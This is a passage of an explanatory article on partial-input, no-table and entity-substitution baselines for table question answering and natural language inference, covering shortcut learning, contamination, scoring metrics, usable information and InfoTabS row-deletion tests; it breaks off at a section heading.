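# Partial-input and entity-replacement baselines in table question answering

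## Table question answering and its missing-input controls

Table question answering is the task of answering a question in ordinary language from a given table, such as a list of football results from Wikipedia or a page of a company's accounts. The answer might be one cell, a number that takes some arithmetic, or a few sentences of explanation. Researchers use the task to test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tables, questions and reference answers. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separates retrieval questions, which a model can answer by finding the right cell, from reasoning questions, which need a further step such as counting or comparing. The survey also covers table fact verification, in which a model judges whether a statement about a table is true, because researchers can recast such statements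 as questions.

A high score on such a benchmark looks like evidence that a model can read tables. It is good evidence only if the answers came from the table, and a model has several other ways to get them. To find out how much those other ways are worth, researchers withhold part of the input, or alter it, and score the model again. A small invented example is enough to show how this works. A company has offices in four capital cities:

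| Country | Capital | Staff | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Tokyo | 85 | 2004 |
| Norway | Oslo | 60 | 2008 |
| Kenya | Nairobi | 40 | 2011 |
| Peru | Lima | 25 | 2015 |
| Total | | 210 | |

And a benchmark asks three questions about it:

- The lookup question: how many people work in the Lima office? (25)
- The comparison question: which office has more staff, Oslo or Nairobi? (Oslo)
- The capital question: what is the capital of Japan? (Tokyo)

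### Answers that do not come from the table

The capital question is the obvious weak spot, because any current model can answer it from parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights during training. How many benchmark questions can be answered this way depends on the model. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions about text, *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini got 13.1% exactly right when given only the question, and the newer GPT-5 got 25.0%. A no-table score from a few years ago is therefore a poor guide to what today's models can do without the table.

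A question can require outside knowledge and still require the table. If the lookup question had asked about the office in the country where Machu Picchu is, a model would need to know that this is Peru, and would then still have to find the 25. The sorting rule in *TABVERSE* (2026), a benchmark of table questions, lets outside knowledge help identify the right row, but a question fits one of its categories only if the final answer requires the table. This rule would admit the Machu Picchu question but not the capital question.

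The comparison question has a different fault in its wording. It names both candidates, so random guessing is right half the time. If the question writers tended to name the larger office first, a model trained on their questions could do better than half without learning anything about offices. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent such shortcuts in *TabFact*, a set of 118,000 statements about Wikipedia tables, each either true or false. Their workers made the false statements by rewriting true ones, kept the style and length of the original, and could not simply add "not" or "never".

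A model can also use the answer prior, which is how often each answer occurs in the dataset. If "Tokyo" were correct for 60 questions in every 1,000, a program that always printed "Tokyo" would score 6%. The prior can depend on the type of question. In a benchmark of short tables, most "how many" questions have small answers, so a model that guesses 2 or 3 will do better than one that guesses 47.

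A model can also infer a hidden cell from the remaining cells. If the 25 in the Lima row is hidden, the model can recover it by subtracting 85, 60 and 40 from the total of 210. If "Peru" is hidden, the model can guess it from "Lima". Both cases are hard to classify. The subtraction is valid table reading but not the lookup the question was written for, and the guess at Peru combines table reading with parametric knowledge.

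The last route is contamination, the presence of benchmark material in a model's training data. If someone put the office table and its questions online and a developer trained a model on that page, the model could produce the 25 from memory, even though general knowledge about Peru would not supply it. Zhou and colleagues warn that WikiTableQuestions and TabFact, two of the most popular benchmarks, may have this problem. The clearest evidence comes from outside question answering. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites work by Bordt and colleagues showing that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tabular datasets word for word.

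Rewording the prompt is a weak defence against memorisation. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of table reasoning, presents each example in 35 formats, so a model that has memorised only one of them scores 1/35, or about 2.8%, on that example. This deals with memorised strings but does little about memorised facts, because an answer such as Tokyo is the same in all 35 formats. *The Mighty ToRR* acknowledges that some contamination may remain.

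### Shortcuts in the dataset and shortcuts in the model

These are all shortcuts, or ways to reach the right answer without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. A dataset can contain a shortcut that a particular model doesn't use, though people easily infer the second from the first. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a toy experiment. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so the network could separate the two equally well by shape, position or the number of white pixels. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but any of the three rules would have produced that result. When the researchers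 moved the stars and moons to other corners, its performance fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to go by position.

The pictures contained a position shortcut regardless of the network trained on them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) finds that whether a network uses a shortcut depends on both how well the cue predicts the label and the cue's availability, meaning how easily the network can extract the cue from its input.

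The capital question works the same way. A model that learned in training that Tokyo is the capital can use this shortcut to answer without the table. With the table present, it prints "Tokyo" whether it reads the cell or uses the shortcut, so the answer alone doesn't show which it did. Removing the table shows that the model can use the shortcut. Changing the cell and checking whether the answer changes too tests whether the model uses it when the table is present.

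### The controls

A partial-input baseline is a model's score when part of the intended input is removed. In table question answering, the simplest version is the no-table baseline, in which the model is given only the question. Researchers ran the same control on text well before the current models. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) describes a 2018 study by Kaushik and Lipton in which a model given only the questions scored 91% on one task from bAbI, a set of simple reading exercises. The best model given the full input scored 93%.

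A no-image baseline applies to tables that contain pictures. If the office table showed flags instead of country names in its first column, the experimenter would replace each flag with a neutral tag such as "[image]" and leave the text unchanged. The lookup and comparison questions would be as easy as before, because neither requires the flags. A model can get a decent no-image score from questions like these without doing anything clever.

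Entity masking is meant to keep a model from answering from memory by replacing names with placeholders in both the table and the question. Entity substitution replaces them with other names or facts of the same type. These methods change the Japan row and the capital question as follows.

| Control | Japan row | Capital question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | Japan, Tokyo, 85, 2004 | What is the capital of Japan? | Tokyo |
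| No table | (nothing) | What is the capital of Japan? | Tokyo |
| No image (flags in the first column) | [image], Tokyo, 85, 2004 | What is the capital of Japan? | Tokyo |
| Entity masking | Country A, City A, 85, 2004 | What is the capital of Country A? | City A |
| Substitution with invented names | Veldania, Torrim, 85, 2004 | What is the capital of Veldania? | Torrim |
| Substitution of a fact | Japan, Osaka, 85, 2004 | What is the capital of Japan? | Osaka |

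Masking removes legitimate knowledge along with the shortcut. For example, nobody can connect Machu Picchu with "Country D". Invented names have the same drawback but read more naturally. Changing a fact while keeping the real names makes the table contradict what a model may have memorized, so a model that answers "Tokyo" when the cell says "Osaka" has not followed the table. Researchers can measure this effect with the counterfactual gap, which is the accuracy on the original data minus the accuracy on matched data with changed facts.

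### Two opposite things called entity replacement

The literature uses "entity replacement" for two procedures with opposite purposes. *Knowledge-Aware Reasoning over Multimodal Semi-structured Tables* (Mathur, Bafna and colleagues, 2024) uses it to restore information. Its benchmark, MMTabQA, has pictures where the original tables had names, and its "oracle" condition gives the model the original names again. In the office table, this replaces the Japanese flag with the word "Japan". The model's score in this condition serves as an upper bound because it estimates how well the model would do if it recognised every picture perfectly.

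Entity substitution replaces true information, for example by changing "Tokyo" to "Osaka" or "Torrim", to make memorised knowledge useless or misleading. If a model relied on memory, its score should fall.

Oracle entity replacement does not test whether a model relies on memorised facts. It puts real names back in the table, which makes recall easier. The capital question, for example, is easiest to answer from memory when the table contains the word "Japan". A reader who mistakes an oracle score for a substitution score could therefore wrongly conclude that a model scoring 85% after "entity replacement" has passed a test of memorisation.

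### How the answers are scored

These comparisons all depend on the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct. Exact match requires the whole answer to match the reference, usually after normalizing capitalization and punctuation. It suits one-word answers but is too strict for others. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which "Jan 1" is marked wrong because the reference is "01-01", and *RUST-BENCH* (2025) reports the same problem with longer answers to table questions. Looser normalization helps, but scores are not comparable when systems normalize answers differently.

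Substring match gives credit if the reference answer appears anywhere in the response. If the reference is 25, "The Lima office employs 25 people" is correctly accepted, but "125" is accepted too. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) avoids this by counting only whole words and phrases. Whole-word matching still gives credit to a response that mentions the reference answer only to reject it. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which gets full credit if the reference is Edward Hopper.

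For sentence-length answers, many benchmarks use ROUGE-L, which Lin introduced in *ROUGE* for scoring summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words, the reference has $m$ and the response has $n$, then recall is $R = L/m$, precision is $P = L/n$, and the usual balanced score is $2PR/(P+R)$. Suppose the reference is "The Oslo office has more staff than the Nairobi office" and the response swaps the two cities. Each has ten words and they share eight in order, so the response scores 0.8 even though it reverses the claim. The correct one-word response "Oslo" scores 0.18.

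Some versions of ROUGE-L use recall alone, which rewards padding. *The Power of Order* (2026), a study of the effects of shuffling a table's rows and columns, gives an example. Asked which sports competition had the largest average attendance, a model copied out most of the table and never gave a proper answer. Its ROUGE-L recall was still 1.0 because the copied text included the correct name. Scores can also be too low when the reference is a short phrase. *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) finds that correct answers then lose marks for being full sentences.

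In missing-input tests, a model can often supply most of a reference sentence's wording without the missing cell, so a small ROUGE-L gap between two conditions may mean only that the metric is insensitive. The alternative is to have a second language model judge the answers. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, tested such a judge on answers they had built to be right or wrong. It accepted 95.8% of the right answers and 0.8% of the wrong ones, while two standard text-overlap and similarity scores did not separate the two groups. That result is encouraging, but it does not automatically carry over to other data. The judge in *Not One Belief* fell below the accuracy threshold that the study had set in advance.

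### Chance comes first

A partial-input score is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score. Guessing among $k$ equally likely options scores $1/k$ on average, which is 50% for a true-or-false task and 25% for four options. When some answers are more common than others, a better baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer. TabFact's test set has roughly equal numbers of true and false statements, so a program that always answers "true" gets about half of them right.

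Simple baselines score much lower on open-ended questions. *ManyModalQA* (Hannan, Jain and Bansal, 2020) contains 10,190 questions about text, images and tables, all with one-word answers, of which 5,032 are distinct. Giving every test question the most common answer from the fine-tuning data (data set aside for a last round of training) scored 2.41% overall and 1.87% on the table questions. Another baseline, which copied the answer of the most similar fine-tuning question, scored 5.61%. The paper also includes a side task, predicting whether a question's answer is in the text, an image or a table, on which always choosing the most common label scored 37.14%. A question-only model that scored 37% would therefore be far above these baselines on the main task but no better than the most common label on the side task.

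Averages over mixed question types hide this. *VELD-QA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, finds that the order of difficulty reverses when the documents are missing, partly because some chart questions offer two choices and so reward guessing. The scoring rule can also change the floor. Without the table, a model might answer the comparison question with "either Oslo or Nairobi". Exact match gives this answer no credit, but substring match gives it full credit, which raises the floor for such questions from a half to one.

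Without the office table, a model that answers the capital question correctly from memory, guesses at random between Oslo and Nairobi, and gets the Lima question wrong has an expected exact-match score of 1.5 out of 3, or 50%. Random guessing would give the same expected score on a benchmark made up entirely of two-option comparison questions.

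## Natural language inference without the premise

Much of the reasoning about partial-input baselines comes from natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Checking a statement against a table is nearly the same task, with the table as the premise. A model that does well on NLI without the premise therefore raises the same questions as one that does well without the table.

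Most of the studies use SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which Bowman and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). It contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. The premises are captions of photographs, and crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reproduce the example from the workers' instructions:

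| Role | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Premise | Two dogs are running through a field. |
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

The three labels are about equally common, so a program that always gives the most common one scores about 34%.

### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, fastText, on the hypotheses alone. It treats a text as a bag of single words and word pairs and does not model grammar. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly. On MultiNLI, a later dataset whose premises also come from fiction, letters and telephone calls, it scored 53.9% on the kinds of text it had trained on and 52.3% on other kinds. Always choosing the most common label in MultiNLI would have scored about 35%.

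In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran this control on ten datasets with a neural network (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018). The network scored 69.0% on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On one of those six, SPR, it scored 86.6% without the premise, compared with 80.6% for the best published system, which used the premise. On the other four datasets, the network gave the most common label every time.

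The clues come from the way people write sentences to order. A quick way to write a true hypothesis is to generalise, so "dog" becomes "animal" and an exact number becomes "at least three". For a neutral one, workers added a detail or a motive that the caption didn't mention. For a contradiction, they often negated something or put the person to sleep, since sleep rules out almost any activity in a photograph. Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly each word $w$ points to a label $l$ with the ratio $p(l \mid w) = \text{count}(w,l)/\text{count}(w)$. Some of their results for SNLI:

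| Word in the hypothesis | Occurrences | Label | $p(l \mid w)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| instrument | 20 | entailment | 0.90 |
| tall | 44 | neutral | 0.93 |
| sleeping | 108 | contradiction | 0.88 |
| Nobody | 52 | contradiction | 1.00 |

None of these words is common, so a classifier has to combine many small clues, including the length of the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. They also suspect that the instructions primed the workers, because the official example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, all of which were clues in the dataset.

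Hypotheses written by language models reveal their labels more than those written by crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write new hypotheses using the SNLI instructions. A hypothesis-only BERT classifier scored between 86% and 96% on the new datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs. Other benchmarks with items written by a language model could have the same problem.

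Some of what a hypothesis-only model learns is ordinary knowledge. Many SPR hypotheses state that someone or something was sentient during an event. The model correctly judged that "Experts" were sentient and "The campaign" was not. A reader could make both judgments without the premise, just as they could name the capital of Japan without a table. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of problem from a statistical quirk such as "Nobody".

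### What a high score leaves open

A hypothesis-only score of 67% shows that SNLI contains a shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues also concluded that full-input models "rely heavily" on it. Their evidence came from splitting the test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" examples, which it had misclassified. Given the full input, three strong models of the time scored between 92.4% and 93.4% on the easy examples and between 69.4% and 72.7% on the hard ones.

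The gap suggests the conclusion but doesn't establish it, because hard examples may be hard for several reasons. For instance, fastText and the full-input model will both tend to get a mislabelled pair wrong. The scores on the hard subset are also evidence against heavy reliance on fastText's clues. A model that used only those clues would get every hard example wrong, because the subset consists of the examples fastText got wrong. The three models got about 70% of them right, so they must have been using something else, most likely the premise.

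A better test is to change the premise, as one would change a cell in a table. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. Trained on SNLI, RoBERTa scored 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% from the full input. They picked examples that a shortcut could solve, meaning that either the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labeled them correctly. They then kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct.

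In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, the girl is in a lush green field, so the hypothesis is a contradiction. In the edited premise, she is in the middle of the Sahara, so it is an entailment. A model that relies only on the hypothesis makes the same prediction for both versions, so if it was right before the edit, it must be wrong afterwards.

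The researchers edited 300 SNLI examples, 50 for each possible change of label. A second annotator, who did not see the intended labels, largely agreed with them. The full-input RoBERTa model, with no further training, gave the new label this often:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | | 78% |
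| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | |

The average is 73%. A bag-of-words model with the full input scored 16% on the same examples, so the edits had not simply added new give-away words. Another 300 edits were made to a related dataset, in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The results were 75% and 76% for the two directions.

Srikanth and Rudinger describe the results as consistently above 70%, which overlooks the 42%. When an edit made a neutral hypothesis true, the model missed the change more than half the time. One possible explanation is that neutral hypotheses carry strong clues, such as added motives, which kept the model predicting "neutral". The experiment doesn't settle this, but it does show that a model can learn to use the premise from a dataset in which the hypothesis alone would often have been enough to predict the label. The paper calls partial-input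 baselines "agnostic warning signs": a high score shows that a full-input model could be ignoring the context, but finding out whether it does takes another experiment.

A partial-input model may get a high score by reasonable means. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC and found that the models often tried to guess the missing question and then answer it. The guess matched the real question in 83% of successful attempts of this kind and 9% of failed ones. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model got its answer, and the researchers could not rule out contamination. But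 if the traces are roughly accurate, the models answered some questions by reconstructing them, which takes some of the knowledge those questions were testing.

In other traces, the model described plain shortcuts. One question asked which of four objects would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because everything else belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model answered incorrectly. The score alone would not have shown whether the model had used this shortcut or inferred the missing question.

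### What a low score leaves open

Poor performance by a model without the premise does not show that a dataset is sound, though researchers have also read the baseline that way. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They made three copies of every SNLI example, labelled one as entailment, one as neutral and one as contradiction, and replaced each premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model cannot beat chance on this dataset because every hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a full-input model can score 100% by copying the premise.

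A premise-only baseline would catch that trick at once. Feng and colleagues therefore built another version, in which they added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. Each pair of code words identified a label, but no single code word did. A smaller version with four items and two coloured tags works the same way. The label is "entailment" if the tags match and "contradiction" if they differ:

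| Item | Tag on the premise | Tag on the hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | red | entailment |
| 2 | red | blue | contradiction |
| 3 | blue | red | contradiction |
| 4 | blue | blue | entailment |

Items 1 and 3 both have a red tag on the hypothesis but have opposite labels, so a hypothesis-only model can't use the red tag to tell them apart. The blue tag is just as uninformative, and the model scores 50%. A premise-only model also scores 50% for the same reason. A model given both tags can compare them and score 100% without using any of the words in either sentence.

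These four items even meet a requirement that sounds stricter. *Competency Problems* (2021) assumes that no single feature in a language understanding task should carry information about the label by itself. Neither tag carries such information on its own, but the task is still trivial.

Real datasets also contain clues that only appear when the two inputs are combined. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on SNLI with three different inputs. It scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone, 74.6% with the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise, and 88.3% with the full input. They report that the model with the extra noun solved 15% of the "hard" examples, meaning the 29.9% of the test set that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. This matches the 4.5-point gain in accuracy (4.5/29.9 is 15%).

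In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the last noun of the premise is "camera". The model wrongly predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone, but correctly predicted contradiction when "camera" was added. The training set contains several captions of children smiling at a camera, paired with hypotheses about children crying.

Feng and colleagues call the extra noun an artifact because it looks useless to a human. That seems slightly too strong, since people tend to smile for cameras, and a person forced to guess might also lean towards contradiction. But using one noun that happens to correlate with the label is very different from reading the premise, and the ordinary hypothesis-only baseline could not detect this shortcut.

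Removing the examples that a baseline can solve doesn't get rid of this problem. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) took samples of nearly 300 pairs each from the easy and hard subsets of SNLI and labelled them with a crude rule. For each premise, the rule ranked the hypotheses by how many words and phrases they shared with the premise, then labelled the closest an entailment and the furthest a contradiction. It did better on the hard sample than on the easy one. The hard subset has fewer clues inside the hypothesis, but word overlap may be a better clue there. Similarly, SWAG is a multiple-choice benchmark whose wrong answers were chosen because they fooled partial-input classifiers and other simple models, but BERT then solved it easily with the full input, as Feng and colleagues recount.

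Researchers still treat a low hypothesis-only score as evidence that a dataset lacks simple artifacts. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) built an NLI benchmark on Southeast Asian culture and gave two models only the hypotheses. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected by chance with three labels. The researchers concluded that the dataset was robust against simple artifacts. In the same appendix, however, they report that a rule based on word overlap scored 54.1% on the benchmark's normal set, which gives every premise one hypothesis of each kind. Measuring the overlap requires both the premise and the hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only baseline could not have detected this artifact.

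The low scores are also weak evidence about the hypotheses. The usual baseline trains a new model on the reduced examples, so it can learn the habits of the dataset's writers. Chomphooyod and colleagues instead prompted ready-made models without this training. "Neutral" is also a sensible answer when there is no premise, and a model that always gave it would have an average F1 of only 16.7% on three equally common labels. A score below chance may therefore result from the models often answering "neutral".

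A partial-input baseline thus tests whether one kind of model can find a shortcut in one part of the input. If it succeeds, the shortcut exists, but a full-input model may or may not use it. A failure shows only that the model tested did not find a shortcut there.

### Usable information

The phrase "that model did not find" has a formal counterpart. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define how much an input says about a label to an observer with limited abilities:

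$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $Y$ is the label and $X$ is the input, which could be the hypothesis, the premise or both. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for an empty input. $\mathcal V$, the predictive family, is the set of models that the observer may choose from, such as every model that someone could get by fine-tuning BERT. A model $f$ in this family takes an input $x$ and gives each label $y$ a probability, written $f[x](y)$. The two terms on the right are:

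$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big]$$

$-\log_2 f[x](y)$ is a penalty in bits. The penalty is 0 when a model gives the correct label a probability of 1, 1 bit when the probability is 1/2, and 2 bits when it is 1/4. $\mathbb E$ is the average over the data, and $\inf$ is the lowest average penalty that any model in the family can reach or get arbitrarily close to. Usable information is therefore the reduction in this lowest average penalty when the models are given the input.

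For the four tagged items, two labels are "entailment" and two are "contradiction". With an empty input, the best a model can do is to give each label a probability of 1/2, so $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) = 1$ bit. Suppose that $\mathcal V$ contains models that can compare the two tags. The calculation for each input is then:

| Input $X$ | $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ | $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ | $I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y)$ |
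|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis tag | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Premise tag | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both tags | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The last row depends on the choice of $\mathcal V$. Consider a family of simpler models that give each tag a fixed weight and add the weights up. Code red as $+1$ and blue as $-1$, and let $p$ and $h$ be the premise and hypothesis tags. The model computes a score $s = a + bp + ch$ and turns it into a probability of entailment, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The score leans towards the correct label by $a+b+c$ for item 1, $-(a+b-c)$ for item 2, $-(a-b+c)$ for item 3 and $a-b-c$ for item 4. These four values add up to zero whatever the weights are, so raising one lowers the total of the others. Because the penalty is a convex function of the lean, the average penalty can't fall below its value at a lean of zero, which is 1 bit. The two tags together therefore contain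 no usable information for this family, even though comparing their colours gives the label.

An additive model can reach 75% accuracy on the four items by answering "contradiction" unless both tags are red. Its usable information is still zero, because its confident mistake on item 4 subtracts at least as much as its correct answers on the other three add.

Xu and colleagues make the same point with encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, which puts no limit on computation, an encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text, but it carries almost none for a model that can't break the code. Their measure equals Shannon's when $\mathcal V$ contains every possible model. If a partial-input baseline finds zero usable information, that result therefore holds only for the model family tested, and a stronger family may find some in the same input. The rise in question-only score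 from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 on MuSiQue is an informal example.

Estimating usable information takes two training runs. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tune one copy of a model on the real inputs and another on empty strings, and compare their penalties on held-out data. Their averages for BERT on SNLI, in bits, were:

| Label | Premise and hypothesis | The same words in random order | Hypothesis only | Premise only |
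|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.19 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Neutral | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| Contradiction | 1.31 | 1.22 | 0.59 | −0.02 |

Certainty about three equally common labels would be worth about 1.58 bits. The hypothesis supplies roughly half of what BERT extracts from the full pair, and the premise alone supplies nothing. That doesn't make the premise useless, as the tags show. Ethayarajh and colleagues also use a conditional version of the measure, which gives the value of an input to a model that already has another one:

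$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B \cup \{X\})$$

With the hypothesis tag as $B$ and the premise tag as $X$, this is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit, although the premise tag alone gave 0 bits. For SNLI, the averages over the three labels are 1.19 bits for the full pair and 0.57 for the hypothesis alone, so the premise adds about 0.62 bits once BERT has the hypothesis. Some of this gain may come from clues such as "camera". The small loss from scrambling the words also suggests that much of the task requires little grammar.

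Usable information, like accuracy, does not show how a model actually reaches its answers. BERT can extract 0.57 bits from the hypothesis alone, but another BERT model trained on full pairs might get the same labels from the premise. The only way to test that is to change the input, for example by rewriting the premise. The measure also needs a probability for each possible label, which is simple with three labels and much harder when the answer is free text. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave open-ended generation to future work.

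## InfoTabS: verifying statements without the table

InfoTabS applies natural language inference to tables. The premise is a Wikipedia infobox, the two-column box of facts at the side of an article, and the hypothesis is a short statement about it. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2020) collected 2,540 infoboxes for *INFOTABS*. For each infobox, several crowd workers each wrote one statement that was true given the table, one that was false, and one that could be either. These three labels are the same as SNLI's, and each applies to about a third of the 23,738 statements.

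The instructions discouraged easy tricks such as adding "not" or changing a number. The researchers still expected the workers to leave clues in their wording, so they built three test sets, each with 1,800 statements about 200 tables:

- The standard set has the same kinds of tables and statements as the training data.
- In the edited set, experts changed as few words as they could (2.2 on average) to make true statements false and false ones true.
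- The new-topic set has tables on subjects that are missing from the training data, such as diseases and festivals.

InfoTabS gives the example "Album X was released in the 21st century", which becomes false when "in" is replaced by "before". If the workers tended to write true statements by turning an exact year into a century, a classifier that had learned this habit would label both versions true and get the edited one wrong. However, the experts did not edit the neutral statements, so a classifier can still use any clues that mark a statement as neutral on about a third of the edited set.

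### Scores with and without the table

The main models were BERT and RoBERTa, which Gupta, Mehta and colleagues trained on InfoTabS with each table row turned into a sentence. They also tested a RoBERTa model that had trained only on SNLI. Accuracy, in percent:

| Model and input | Standard | Edited | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, statement only | 60.5 | 48.3 | 48.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, statement and a random table | 65.1 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
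| RoBERTa-large, statement and its table | 74.9 | 65.6 | 64.9 |
| BERT-base, statement only | 63.5 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base, statement and its table | 63.5 | 52.6 | 48.2 |
| RoBERTa-large trained on SNLI, statement and its table | 53.6 | 53.7 | 46.0 |
| People | 84.0 | 83.9 | 79.3 |

Guessing would score 33.3%, so the statements alone reveal a good deal about the labels. The statement-only score drops by 12 points on the edited set, probably because the clues learned in training now point to the wrong label. The edited statements don't seem harder in themselves, since people did equally well on both sets, and so did the SNLI model, which could not have learned the InfoTabS workers' habits. People and the SNLI model both did worse on the new-topic set, so some of the drop there probably comes from the set being harder.

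RoBERTa-large scored 14 to 17 points higher with the right table than with the statement alone. But even with the table, it lost 9 points on the edited set, which suggests that it had learned some of the same clues. The table did not improve BERT-base's score on the standard set, though its full-input score of 63.5%, seen alone, could be mistaken for evidence of mediocre table reading.

An unrelated table can't help to verify a statement, yet the model trained with random tables beat the statement-only RoBERTa-large by 4.6 points on the standard set. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues don't explain this, but they recommend comparing future models with the best table-free score, whichever method produces it. That seems right, and it reduces RoBERTa-large's advantage on the standard set to less than 10 points.

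### Deleting rows

The statement-only scores come from separate networks, so, as with SNLI, they can't show whether or how the 74.9% model used its tables. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) tested this by changing the input to the full-input RoBERTa-large and checking whether its predictions changed as they should.

Their running example is the infobox for the album *Breakfast in America*, which gives its length as 46:06. The statement that it is a pop album with a length of 46 minutes is true given the table. If someone deletes the length row, the table no longer settles the matter and the prediction should become "neutral". If someone deletes the producer row, nothing should change. Crowd workers marked which rows mattered for each statement, and the researchers then deleted rows of each kind. These are the percentages of wrong responses, averaged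 over the three test sets:

| Prediction before deletion | Relevant row deleted | Irrelevant row deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 75.8 | 6.1 |
| Contradiction | 78.6 | 6.0 |
| Neutral | 7.7 | 4.2 |

When RoBERTa lost the evidence for an entailment or contradiction, it responded wrongly more than three quarters of the time, usually by keeping its old answer. The low error rates in the right column don't show that it used the table, because a model that ignored the table completely would score a perfect 0% there. That model would score 100% in the first two rows of the middle column, so RoBERTa behaved more like a model that ignores the table than one that reads it.

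The model still made some use of the table. Shuffling the rows, which doesn't change the facts, wrongly changed the model's label in 9% to 14% of cases, depending on the test set. A model that looked only at the statement could not have reacted to the order of the rows.

The researchers also compared the rows that mattered to the model with the rows that mattered to people, on 4,600 entailments and contradictions. They counted a row as mattering to the model if deleting it changed the prediction. The model got 70% of these examples right, but in only 21% of the examples did it both get the answer right and use all the relevant rows. In 46% of the examples, no deletion changed the prediction, which they took to mean that the model had ignored the table.

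That last inference is slightly hasty, because if two rows support the same answer, deleting either one may change nothing, even for a model that reads both. The deletion test also doesn't show why a model keeps its answer. RoBERTa may have used the wording of the statement, or it may have learned the album's length when it was trained on Wikipedia.

### Editing the statement

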